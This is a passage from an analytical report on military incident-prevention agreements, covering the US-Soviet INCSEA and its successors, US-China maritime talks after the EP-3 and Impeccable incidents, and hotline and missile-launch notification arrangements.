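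- entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of an emergency
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces inside a "Special Caution Area," a region that both sides have agreed to treat as risky
- interfering with the signals the other side uses to command its forces

For each danger, the agreement specifies what the personnel involved should do. For example, if a crew believes that a laser is endangering it, it radios the other side, which must investigate and switch the laser off if it could do harm. The agreement lists radio frequencies and standard phrases, and includes the special signals that the navies had developed under INCSEA. Like INCSEA, it uses attachés and an annual meeting, in this case of a Joint Military Commission. Either side may refuse a proposed Special Caution Area or end an existing one, and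 the agreement does not affect rights of self-defense or navigation.

### Counting incidents

The usual evidence for INCSEA's success is that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40. Pedrozo writes that this happened within two years of the agreement taking effect, citing a 2009 article by the retired admiral Eric McVadon. In Chai's older and more exact version, there were more than 100 *serious* incidents a year in the late 1960s, and Navy Secretary John Lehman reported about 40 *potentially dangerous* ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Chai's footnote leads to *Washington Post* stories of March and April 1984, which Lynn-Jones quoted in 1985. The lower figure therefore covers a single year, a decade after the signing, and the two-year claim looks like an error introduced in retelling.

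Even the older version is weak. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not be the same category. If "potentially dangerous" is broader, the true fall was larger than reported, and if it is narrower, the fall was smaller. Chai gives no separate source for the figure of 100. Lehman did have some reason not to flatter the Soviets, because a threatening Soviet Navy helped justify the fleet of almost 600 ships he was building.

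Winkler's own lists suggest a smaller decline. Bogart, in *Book Review*, reports that they contain some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents from then until 2016, or roughly nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. But the earlier list must omit most of the incidents behind the late 1960s figure of 100 a year. The later list also includes encounters with Chinese forces and probably reflects better reporting, since the agreement gave both navies a reason to record incidents. Neither comparison reliably measures the change.

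None of these figures is a rate, either, because nobody seems to have published how often the two navies met. Gorshkov, who signed INCSEA, helped lead a push in the 1970s for a Soviet surface fleet that could challenge the Americans around the world. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the historian Mary Glantz counts 37 purely naval articles in the Soviet General Staff's closed journal in the eight years or so after 1972, against 33 in the previous fourteen. On the American side, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt declared in 1974 that the United States had lost control of the sea lanes, and an alarmed Congress paid for a much larger navy in the 1980s. If incidents fell while both fleets were ambitious and growing, the encounters probably became safer.

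Several things other than INCSEA could have made encounters between the two navies safer. The Vietnam War, which Winkler names as one cause of the incidents, had ended. The Soviet officers whose inexperience had worried their superiors had gained ten more years of experience at sea. New international collision rules took effect in 1977. Better sensors may have reduced the need to sail close to a ship to watch it. The thaw between the superpowers is a less likely explanation, because Lehman's count comes from 1982 and 1983, when relations were bad.

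### How the agreement held up under strain

The navies' handling of particular disputes is more persuasive evidence than the annual totals because specific changes followed specific complaints. Lehman told a news conference in 1983 that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers. Winkler recounts this exchange in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Calmer politics or more experienced crews would not explain that sequence as well.

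The agreement was seventeen months old when it faced its first severe test, the Middle East war of October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports that there were no serious incidents between them, "thanks in part to INCSEA." The case doesn't justify much more credit than that, because both governments had strong reasons to be careful with so many ships so close together, and nobody knows what the same fleets would have done without the agreement.

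The 1980 dispute is more informative about the agreement because the United States nearly suspended the review. The Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. In April the tank landing ship USS *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises. The Americans counted six Soviet violations between April 11 and 18, protested to the Soviet attaché, and then recorded two more incidents. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on May 12. Pentagon officials had already discussed moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna because of the invasion.

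M.J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against delaying the review. He said a delay could let the Soviets claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, forcing the two sides to renegotiate it. He also saw violations as a reason to hold the review, since it was the place to seek redress for them. Cifrino won, and the delegation flew to Moscow two weeks later. The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish outings that usually went with the meeting, while the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews stayed austere for several years. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

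On September 1, 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships at the recovery site. The Americans protested through the INCSEA channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that they told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that the Soviets did. At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegation discussed its conduct openly, and Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth thought it did everything possible to save the agreement. These are American recollections, and a Soviet account might differ. Winkler's book leaves open whether Soviet officials agreed that the Americans were usually in the right.

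The most dramatic collision of the period happened where INCSEA did not apply. In 1979 the Carter administration began sending ships more assertively through waters where it disputed other states' claims. On February 12, 1988, the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to exercise innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through a state's coastal waters. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them.

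INCSEA's rules could not settle the matter, but its annual meeting helped. At the review that summer, a Soviet admiral called such voyages "unnecessarily provocative." Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The Soviet government recognized the right of innocent passage in a joint statement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. By an unwritten understanding, the Americans stopped demonstrating that right in the Black Sea. The June 1989 agreement would not have covered the *Yorktown* either, because it deals with entering territory by mistake and the *Yorktown* had entered on purpose.

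### The revisionist view

In the abstract for *Beyond Competition?*, a Wilson Center talk, the historian Yuan Zhang of Wuhan University disputes the standard view that the two rivals were solving a common problem. He argues from US records that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. He concludes that the agreement did not ease tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation."

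Zhang's account of the motives fits the 1971 memos well. American officials wanted to get through the talks without losing intelligence or freedom of action. The rules also suited them, because a ban on hindering formations and flight operations most helps the navy with more aircraft carriers, which was the American one. The Soviet Navy gained prestige and perhaps better control of its captains. These uneven benefits don't count against the agreement, since two states can want the same rule for different reasons, and the rule may last longer if each gets something it values that the other doesn't mind giving up.

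His conclusion is harder to assess, and much depends on the word "merely." The new form of confrontation was often a written complaint to an attaché, followed in the summer by an argument over photographs. Tension remained, but the agreement was meant to prevent accidents, not to remove tension, and by that standard the change was a success.

There is little evidence for a stronger version of the criticism, that confrontation moved to places the rules did not cover, such as the Black Sea coast or the depths where submarines trailed each other. The 1988 voyage was part of an American campaign about the law of the sea, and submarines had been hunting each other long before 1972. Chai's description of harassment as a language in which navies signal to hostile leaders would make the idea plausible, since a navy that loses one way of sending a message may look for another.

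### Where it stands now

The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, with breaks of several years. They also continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although Congress had restricted cooperation between the two militaries. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records a meeting in Moscow in June 2016. The delegations met again in Newport in July 2017 and in Moscow in July 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports the next meeting, in Washington.

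Dangerous passes also continued. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Neither pass seems consistent with the "greatest caution" the agreement requires, but because it sets no minimum distance, the Americans had to argue that the passes violated it.

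The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes the latest review on public record, held in Moscow on May 25, 2021, the agreement's forty-ninth anniversary. Later reviews may have gone unannounced, but that is doubtful given the wider relationship. The two countries suspended high-level military communication in fall 2021, months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreed to restore it only on February 5, 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Neither government appears to have withdrawn from INCSEA, though Winkler thought the invasion could justify ending some of Russia's similar agreements with Western states.

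Russia still offers such agreements to its neighbors, and not all of them want one. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen announced that Denmark had refused to discuss one, according to *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Kartashov, 2026), a report in a Russian government newspaper. A month earlier, a Russian corvette in the Baltic had fired two red signal flares toward a Danish military helicopter. The embassy blamed the Danes for that encounter and for two others since August 2025, including one in which it said a helicopter was ten meters from a Russian ship. It added that Russia has long had such agreements with many NATO countries.

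## Why the naval model did not transfer to the United States and China

American and Chinese forces meet much as American and Soviet forces did in the 1960s, with one side watching from close by and the other trying to make it leave. The two countries have held talks on safety at sea since the 1990s, and their written rules now overlap heavily with INCSEA's. But they have never signed an agreement of INCSEA's rank, and their rules have held up less well.

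### What the two countries have signed

The US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up a forum, on January 19, 1998. According to Pedrozo, a Pentagon official during the negotiations, the agreement's stated purpose is "promoting common understandings" about what each side's sea and air forces do, and it provides for consultations every year, or more often if both sides agree. As under INCSEA, the two sides take turns hosting and keep the discussions private.

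The MMCA contains no rules about close passes or mock attacks. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article written soon after the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2023, it also lacks the signals that American and Soviet captains used to tell each other their intentions, and it binds only two ministries. By contrast, Warner signed INCSEA for the US president and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier. The American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the MMCA's title because it recalled the Cold War.

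The signals came from a larger group, the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navy chiefs. In 1994 the symposium considered a multilateral INCSEA and dropped the idea. Pedrozo reports that it did so because INCSEA was a political agreement about tension between two states, while the symposium was a place for professional cooperation. In 2000 a working group instead introduced a code for chance encounters. It asks captains to follow much the same rules as INCSEA's, and also not to endanger people or equipment with lasers. In April 2014, at a meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao, 21 navies recommitted to using the signals in what is now the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which is voluntary.

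That November the two defense ministers, Chuck Hagel and Chang Wanquan, signed a memorandum on rules of behavior for encounters at sea and in the air. One annex defined terms, and another set rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming guns, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars at each other. A third annex, added ten months later, covered encounters between aircraft. By the fall of 2015 the two militaries had agreed in writing to most of INCSEA's rules.

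### The EP-3 and the *Impeccable*

The forum's first serious test came before the two countries had agreed to any of these rules. On March 23, 2001, a Chinese frigate threatened the American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* in the Yellow Sea and ordered it to leave. On April 1 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan. China held the crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release.

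*U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) concludes that the MMCA appears to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. Faulting it for not preventing the collision is a little harsh, because no annual meeting can stop two aircraft from colliding. Its failure to help resolve the incident is more damaging, since that is what such a channel is for. The special MMCA meeting on the collision took place in Guam in September, five months after the crew had gone home. By then Washington was complaining that the Chinese pilot had flown unsafely, while Beijing was complaining that the American plane had been there at all.

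On March 8, 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US Navy ship that tows a long underwater listening device. One was a naval intelligence ship, two belonged to civilian agencies and two were commercial. The commercial vessels tried to snag the towed cable and then stopped directly in front of the *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of a similar ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew turned a water hose on them.

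Pedrozo argues that INCSEA's rules would not have prevented either incident, because the navy ships present did not take part directly. This is probably right about the cable and the blocking maneuver. But Griffiths adds that someone shone a searchlight on the *Impeccable*'s bridge at night and that a Chinese military aircraft flew low over the ship. INCSEA's rules would have covered the aircraft, and the searchlight too if a navy ship was responsible.

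### Pedrozo's case against an agreement

Pedrozo gave six reasons in 2012 for refusing a US-Chinese INCSEA. Some have aged badly.

He argued that the navies were too unequal. The United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none, so an agreement would give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Navy a standing it had not earned, and perhaps a larger share of China's defense budget. China built up its navy without the agreement, and its fleet passed the American one in number of ships between 2015 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025). It now has more than 370 ships, compared with 296 in the last count of the American fleet. Ship counts overstate China's position, since the United States has many more carriers, nuclear submarines, and cruisers and destroyers. Still, a navy that operates in the Indian Ocean and in waters around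 Europe is more than a coastal force. Prestige was also part of the reason the Soviet Navy valued INCSEA, so it could count in favor of an agreement.

The objection that an incidents agreement would imply a Cold War relationship has also lost most of its force. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said in 2011 that asking for special rules "almost defines the type of relationship." This was a reason to avoid the agreement's name more than its contents, much of which the two defense ministries adopted a few years later. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) now tells Congress that the PLA measures itself against the United States as its "strong enemy," so an incidents agreement would do little to make the relationship sound more hostile.

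Pedrozo also thought new rules were unnecessary because the international collision regulations and the regional code already covered these encounters. His case that enough rules exist is stronger since the 2014 memorandum and its 2015 annex added more. His expectation that existing measures would prevent incidents if used has held up less well. In 2023 a Chinese fighter made a widely publicized close approach to an American B-52 bomber, eight years after the two sides had agreed on rules for exactly that situation.

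His point about vessels outside the navy still holds in part. After 2001, he writes, China changed its legal argument twice and changed the ships it used each time. It sent the oceanographic agency's vessels under a 2002 law on surveying, and fisheries patrols when it complained of environmental harm in 2006 and 2007. By 2009 it was using cargo ships and trawlers. The Congressional Research Service reports that China still relies mainly on its coast guard and a maritime militia, which includes many fishing boats, to press its claims near home, with the navy over the horizon. When U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described the April 2025 talks, it listed the US Coast Guard in the American delegation but only the PLA Navy and Air Force on the other side.

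This gap has narrowed since 2018, when China put its coast guard under military command, so an agreement between governments could now explicitly include it. The militia is harder to include because China can deny giving a trawler its orders. By the American account, the April 2025 talks were about the conduct of the PLA itself. Pedrozo had written that Chinese military pilots were intercepting American planes much more professionally than in 2001, but this no longer seems to be the general American view.

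Pedrozo's argument from China's conduct is mixed. He lists promises he says China broke, including a 2001 agreement to notify Japan before doing research in its waters and a 2002 declaration with Southeast Asian states on restraint in the South China Sea. But a state may break promises that are burdensome to keep and still follow a rule it gains little by breaking, and trust in the Soviet Union was not why the United States signed INCSEA. His complaint about the MMCA is stronger. He says Chinese delegations used the meetings to protest American arms sales to Taiwan and American military activity near China, and never seriously discussed the legal basis for their objection to the military activity.

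That legal dispute is the explanation that has held up best. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may claim an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extending 200 nautical miles from its shore, where it controls fishing, seabed resources and scientific research. China holds that it may forbid foreign military surveillance in the zone as a hostile act that breaches the convention's clauses on peaceful purposes. The United States holds that beyond the territorial sea, foreign forces keep all high-seas freedoms unrelated to resources.

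Pedrozo, who defends the American reading, notes that the convention restricts peacetime intelligence-gathering only during innocent passage through a territorial sea. He also cites Tommy Koh, the president of the conference that produced the convention. Koh conceded that the text does not clearly settle whether states may conduct military activities in another state's zone, but said "the general understanding" was that they could. The American reading seems better, though the United States is in an awkward position to defend it because it never joined the convention, owing to the provisions on seabed mining.

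Pedrozo thought China might change its mind once its navy sailed far from home, as the Soviet Union did about innocent passage in 1989. So far it has not, even though Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the air defense identification zone off Alaska in July 2024. He also expected China to use any negotiation to ask for a minimum distance from Chinese territory, then for fewer flights, and finally for none. A minimum distance from the coast would ban surveillance over a strip of sea, unlike the distances between ships and aircraft that the Soviets wanted.

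### Who gains from a safer encounter

In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, asked why foreign warships and jets were operating so close to China and advised foreign militaries to "mind your own business" (Yeo, 2023, *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'*). After talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the PLA Navy said it opposed close-in reconnaissance and any threat to China's security "under the pretext of freedom of navigation" (The Standard, *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*).

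Neither statement rejects safety rules, but an objection to them follows easily. A plane flying along the Chinese coast runs some danger whenever a fighter intercepts it, and that danger is one of the few ways China can put pressure on the flights without shooting. A rule that made every interception safe would remove that pressure while the flights continued. To Beijing, it can look like a request to help the United States spy more safely. This is risk compensation again, except that here the state being watched would give up some of its leverage to make the other side safer.

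Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that the United States made about 1,200 reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2025, more than three a day and moderately more than in 2024. The safety talks had resumed in 2024, so the timing fits the objection, but the think tank attributes the increase mainly to drones and better access to air bases in the Philippines.

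American commanders describe the same logic from their side. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive, in the hope that American and partner forces "will vacate the space." Beijing would reject this reading of its motives. If Paparo is right, though, the danger is deliberate, and China would have to give up something it finds useful in order to follow a rule against it.

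Griffiths, who supports an agreement, argues that even a government that provokes an incident deliberately needs it to unfold as planned and needs the other side to understand the message. He doubts that either pilot in 2001 took off intending to cause trouble. Few governments would want a young pilot's misjudgment to decide the timing of a crisis, so China has a reason to control how its forces harass others, even if it wants the harassment to continue.

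The U.S. Naval Institute article accepts that China is unlikely to give up its view of the EEZ, and argues for making the existing arrangements more private and raising them to a higher level. During the Cold War, US Navy headquarters had a stamp for papers meant only for American and Soviet eyes. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. Now each side tends to learn of the other's alleged misconduct from social media, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit that a pilot flew badly once the video has spread around the world. The article also proposes an agreement between the two governments, because Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defense ministry to break off military contacts.

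Keeping complaints private seems the better of these two ideas. A higher-level signature would make walking away more embarrassing, but the leaders who would sign are the ones who ordered the breaks. Private complaints help only if the superiors who receive them disapprove of what the pilot did.

### Talks that stop and start

In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China canceled the MMCA meetings and other military talks. Some routine contacts had been dormant since 2020 or earlier. Xi Jinping promised Joe Biden in November 2023 to reopen the channels, and the MMCA working group met again in April 2024. But late that year the PLA refused a meeting with the US defense secretary and did not take up a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

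The Department of War concludes that China treats military contacts as a way to reward or punish the United States, and does not value them for their own sake. The United States did something similar in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the INCSEA review after Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany. That review took place six months later, but the break over Taiwan lasted well over a year.

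The meetings have kept to their schedule since then. The April 2025 session in Shanghai was the first working-level military meeting of Donald Trump's second term, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*, and others followed in Honolulu that November and in Hawaii in May 2026. At the latest session, held in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, the two sides reviewed a year's experience with the rules of behavior, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks.

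American descriptions of the talks have softened. In April 2025 the stated aim was to reduce unsafe and unprofessional actions by the PLA. By November, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) described the aim as reducing the risk of unsafe "encounters," a word that does not assign blame. Xinhua's *China, US hold military maritime working group meeting* (2025) quotes the Chinese navy as saying that the two sides went through typical cases. INCSEA reviews centered on going through cases, but neither side has published what it conceded, if anything.

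The old dispute at sea continues. On October 20, 2026, the Chinese navy tracked the American warship USS *Charleston* near Sabina Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, and China's military said the ship had "illegally intruded." Reuters' *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026) describes no dangerous maneuver and reports that the last known American operation of this kind in the South China Sea was more than a year earlier. A quieter year may therefore result as much from fewer such operations as from better rules.

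Rougher encounters that fall involved the Philippines, a US treaty ally. The Philippine coast guard said a Chinese coast guard vessel rammed a Philippine boat near the same shoal in September, and China blamed the Philippine side. In October, Manila said a Chinese fighter repeatedly flew close to one of its patrol aircraft, while Beijing said the aircraft had entered the area illegally, according to CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026). The MMCA covers neither case, though either could have drawn in the United States.

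### When one side denies that the other may be there

INCSEA dealt with forces whose right to be on the high seas neither government disputed. A Soviet pilot who flew too low over a carrier was allowed to fly there but had flown unsafely, so his admiral could apologize without conceding anything. Beijing sees a Chinese pilot who flies too close to an American reconnaissance plane as responding to a flight that should not be happening. If his superiors apologized, they would come close to admitting that the plane had a right to a safe flight.

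Rivals can sign an agreement despite such a dispute, as the 2014 memorandum shows, but the dispute makes the agreement less effective. Complaints go to officers who may approve of the conduct, and the annual meeting becomes a place to argue over the activity itself. The suspensions fit this pattern even though disputes over Taiwan triggered them, because Beijing considers American dealings with Taiwan illegitimate in much the same way. With only one pair of rivals to study, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from disputed legitimacy and how much from publicity or the agreement's lower rank.

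The closest Cold War parallel is the dispute over the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, which ended when the Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage and the United States quietly stopped exercising it in the Black Sea. The United States would give up more in a similar bargain with China, because the Black Sea voyages were mainly meant to assert that right, while the flights off the Chinese coast collect intelligence it wants.

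Without such a bargain, the easiest rules to keep are those that do not touch on the legal question. The two states can agree on radio signals, or agree not to point fire-control radar at each other's ships, without conceding anything about whether a ship should be there. A rule on how closely a fighter may approach a reconnaissance plane is harder to keep, because China uses the approach to object to the flight.

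## Hotlines and launch notifications

Notifying a rival of a planned action, or of something that has just gone wrong, requires less of a state than following a rule about how close its fighters may fly, because its forces don't have to change what they do. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a channel for such notifications nine years before INCSEA. Washington and Beijing, however, have found notification about as difficult as rules for the sea and air.

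A notification gives the other side's warning staff an innocent explanation for a missile launch before they detect it. Satellites and radars can show that a missile has taken off and roughly where it is going, but not why it was fired, and the staff may have only minutes to advise their leaders. A notice helps if it arrives before the launch, the staff trust that it came from the other government, and it includes details they can check against their own instruments' readings.

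### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long settlement message from Khrushchev. Before the White House had finished its reply, Moscow sent a tougher message, and the two leaders ended up communicating through the media.

The United States and the Soviet Union had already proposed better communications, but as part of rival plans for complete disarmament, and the Soviet proposal could not be separated from the rest of its plan. In December 1962 the United States offered a list of measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. This led to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up the hotline.

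The hotline between Washington and Moscow linked teleprinters, not telephones, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington in English, and the recipient translated them. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum that set up the line reserves it for "time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. The Americans had argued against listing qualifying situations in advance.

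In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. The Soviet Navy could check the explanation by watching the ships, which made it more credible than an assurance alone. The hotline can also carry threats. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

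### A duty to warn

The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not oblige them to use it. The two governments accepted an obligation to communicate in the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971. Alberque and colleagues report that the Soviet side had wanted joint action against attacks by third parties and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, while the American side had proposed notifications. The final text is much closer to the American proposal.

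The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each side must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and must announce in advance any missile launch that will extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

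The duty to announce launches is much easier to meet than the other two, because a planned test is not embarrassing and a government knows about it weeks ahead. After an accident, a government would have to tell its rival that it might have lost control of a nuclear weapon, perhaps before it understood what had happened. It would also have to judge whether the event could create a risk of nuclear war, because the duty applies only in that case. However, the launch clause sets no minimum notice and does not cover missiles that stay over the launching state's territory or do not fly toward the other state.

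### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983, Senator John Warner, who had signed INCSEA, and Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union set up centers to watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. In their plan, the centers would also have handled nuclear terrorism and discussed doctrine. The centers the two governments agreed on in September 1987 do much less. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the idea to keep Congress out of the negotiations. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the American delegation proposed wider roles, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

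Under the 1987 agreement, which the U.S. State Department has published in full, each side runs a center in its own capital, and a satellite link connects the two. The centers opened on April 1, 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense. They send the notices that other agreements require. Either side may also send messages as a show of goodwill, and all messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The centers do not manage crises, and the hotline remains a separate line for leaders.

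The American staff work in shifts around the clock, translating each incoming message and forwarding it to the relevant agencies. Operators test the line every two hours. In 2022, the center exchanged 2,073 notices with Russia under New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Because the governments agreed on the formats in advance, no senior official has to decide whether to send a routine notice.

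The provision for extra messages proved useful on September 11, 2001, when the United States had raised the alert level of its forces and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia." Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, and Zhukov treat this as evidence that the centers prevent misreadings. The channel did work when another had failed, but Moscow had little reason that day to think the alert was aimed at Russia.

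### One notice, from sender to warning staff

In 1982 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union announce every test of a long-range ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The Soviets refused at the time to consider such measures apart from a full treaty on strategic weapons. In May 1988, with that treaty still unfinished, the United States proposed a separate agreement on launch notices, and the two sides signed it by the end of the month. The U.S. State Department's text of the agreement shows how a notice moves through the system.

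If the United States plans to fire an unarmed intercontinental missile from California into the central Pacific, the American center must send notice at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the missile's payload will come down. The United States may make that area as large as it likes. The notice need not give the hour or the type of missile.

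The message reaches the center in Moscow in English. Its staff translate it and pass it to the officers who watch for missiles. The agreement leaves this step entirely to the receiving government. The notice is valid for four days from the planned date, in this case through Friday. The Americans don't have to send an update if bad weather delays the test until Thursday or if they cancel it.

Suppose a Russian satellite detects a launch from California after the United States has given notice of a missile test. The warning officers check whether the missile came from the announced area within the announced four-day window, and whether it is heading for the announced part of the Pacific. If everything matches, they can treat it as the test. If a second, unannounced missile follows, or the first one heads toward Russia, the notice no longer explains what they are seeing. A false notice would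 therefore do very little to disguise an attack.

For a missile fired from a submerged submarine, the notice may identify the launch area only as a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. Warning officers then have to rely mostly on the date and the impact area.

Reliable launch notices reduce the number of alarms but make each unexplained launch more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning staff sees 100 test launches a year and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000. Without notices, the chance that any particular launch is the attack is about 1 in a million. If notices explain 99 of the 100 tests, the chance that an unexplained launch is the attack rises to about 1 in 10,000. A lost notice can therefore be more dangerous where notices are normal than where nobody sends them.

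### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket. They had told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance, following an established procedure. For reasons that remain unknown, the message never reached the Ministry of Defense or the warning system's operators. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert, and he and his senior commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear launch.

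Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, so its 1995 launch notice went to diplomats. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if it had gone to the Risk Reduction Center in Moscow. They are probably right, because the center belonged to the ministry that needed the information. But any center can lose a message, and the 1995 failure happened inside the receiving government, where the 1988 agreement sets no rules for handling notices.

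The United States has the opposite arrangement, because diplomats run its center while the warning crews belong to the military. The White House (1988) directive that created the American center partly addressed this separation by calling for a deputy staff director from the Defense Department, preferably a senior officer with operational experience.

In June 2000 the two governments agreed on a more ambitious remedy, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, sharing data from their warning systems, including data on other countries' launches. A second agreement that December would have extended launch notices to many shorter-range missiles and to space rockets, but neither agreement took effect.

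### Why the narrow agreements lasted

In a Pacific Forum study, Alberque and colleagues compare the joint center and other ambitious plans with the 1988 agreement, which has no reported disruptions. Disputes over funding, liability and taxes held up the joint center. The George W. Bush administration gave priority to missile defense, and Russia refused to carry out the December agreement while the United States went ahead with missile defenses in Europe.

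The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 is a voluntary scheme under which well over a hundred states are supposed to announce their launches. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States started only in 2010. China, Pakistan and North Korea never joined.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last if they address a danger both sides feel, while broad or intrusive ones tend to fail. They also find that agreements between two states do better than those among many. Both findings rest on few cases, and the agreements differed in more than breadth. The joint center, for example, was caught up in a dispute over missile defense that might also have caused a narrow agreement on the same subject to fail.

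The 1988 agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, and has continued through the war in Ukraine. It has probably survived because a launch notice protects the sender. A government testing a missile doesn't want a nuclear-armed rival to mistake the test for an attack, so it would endanger itself by withholding the notice to punish the rival. Russia even warned the United States in November 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range. The warning did not protect people in Dnipro, but it reduced the risk that the United States would misread the launch.

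### What still operates

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on U.S. and Russian strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The notification agreements did not expire with it. The 1971, 1987 and 1988 agreements are of unlimited duration, and the 1963 memorandum has no end date. The State Department reported in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement remained in force independently of New START, as did a 1989 agreement that requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

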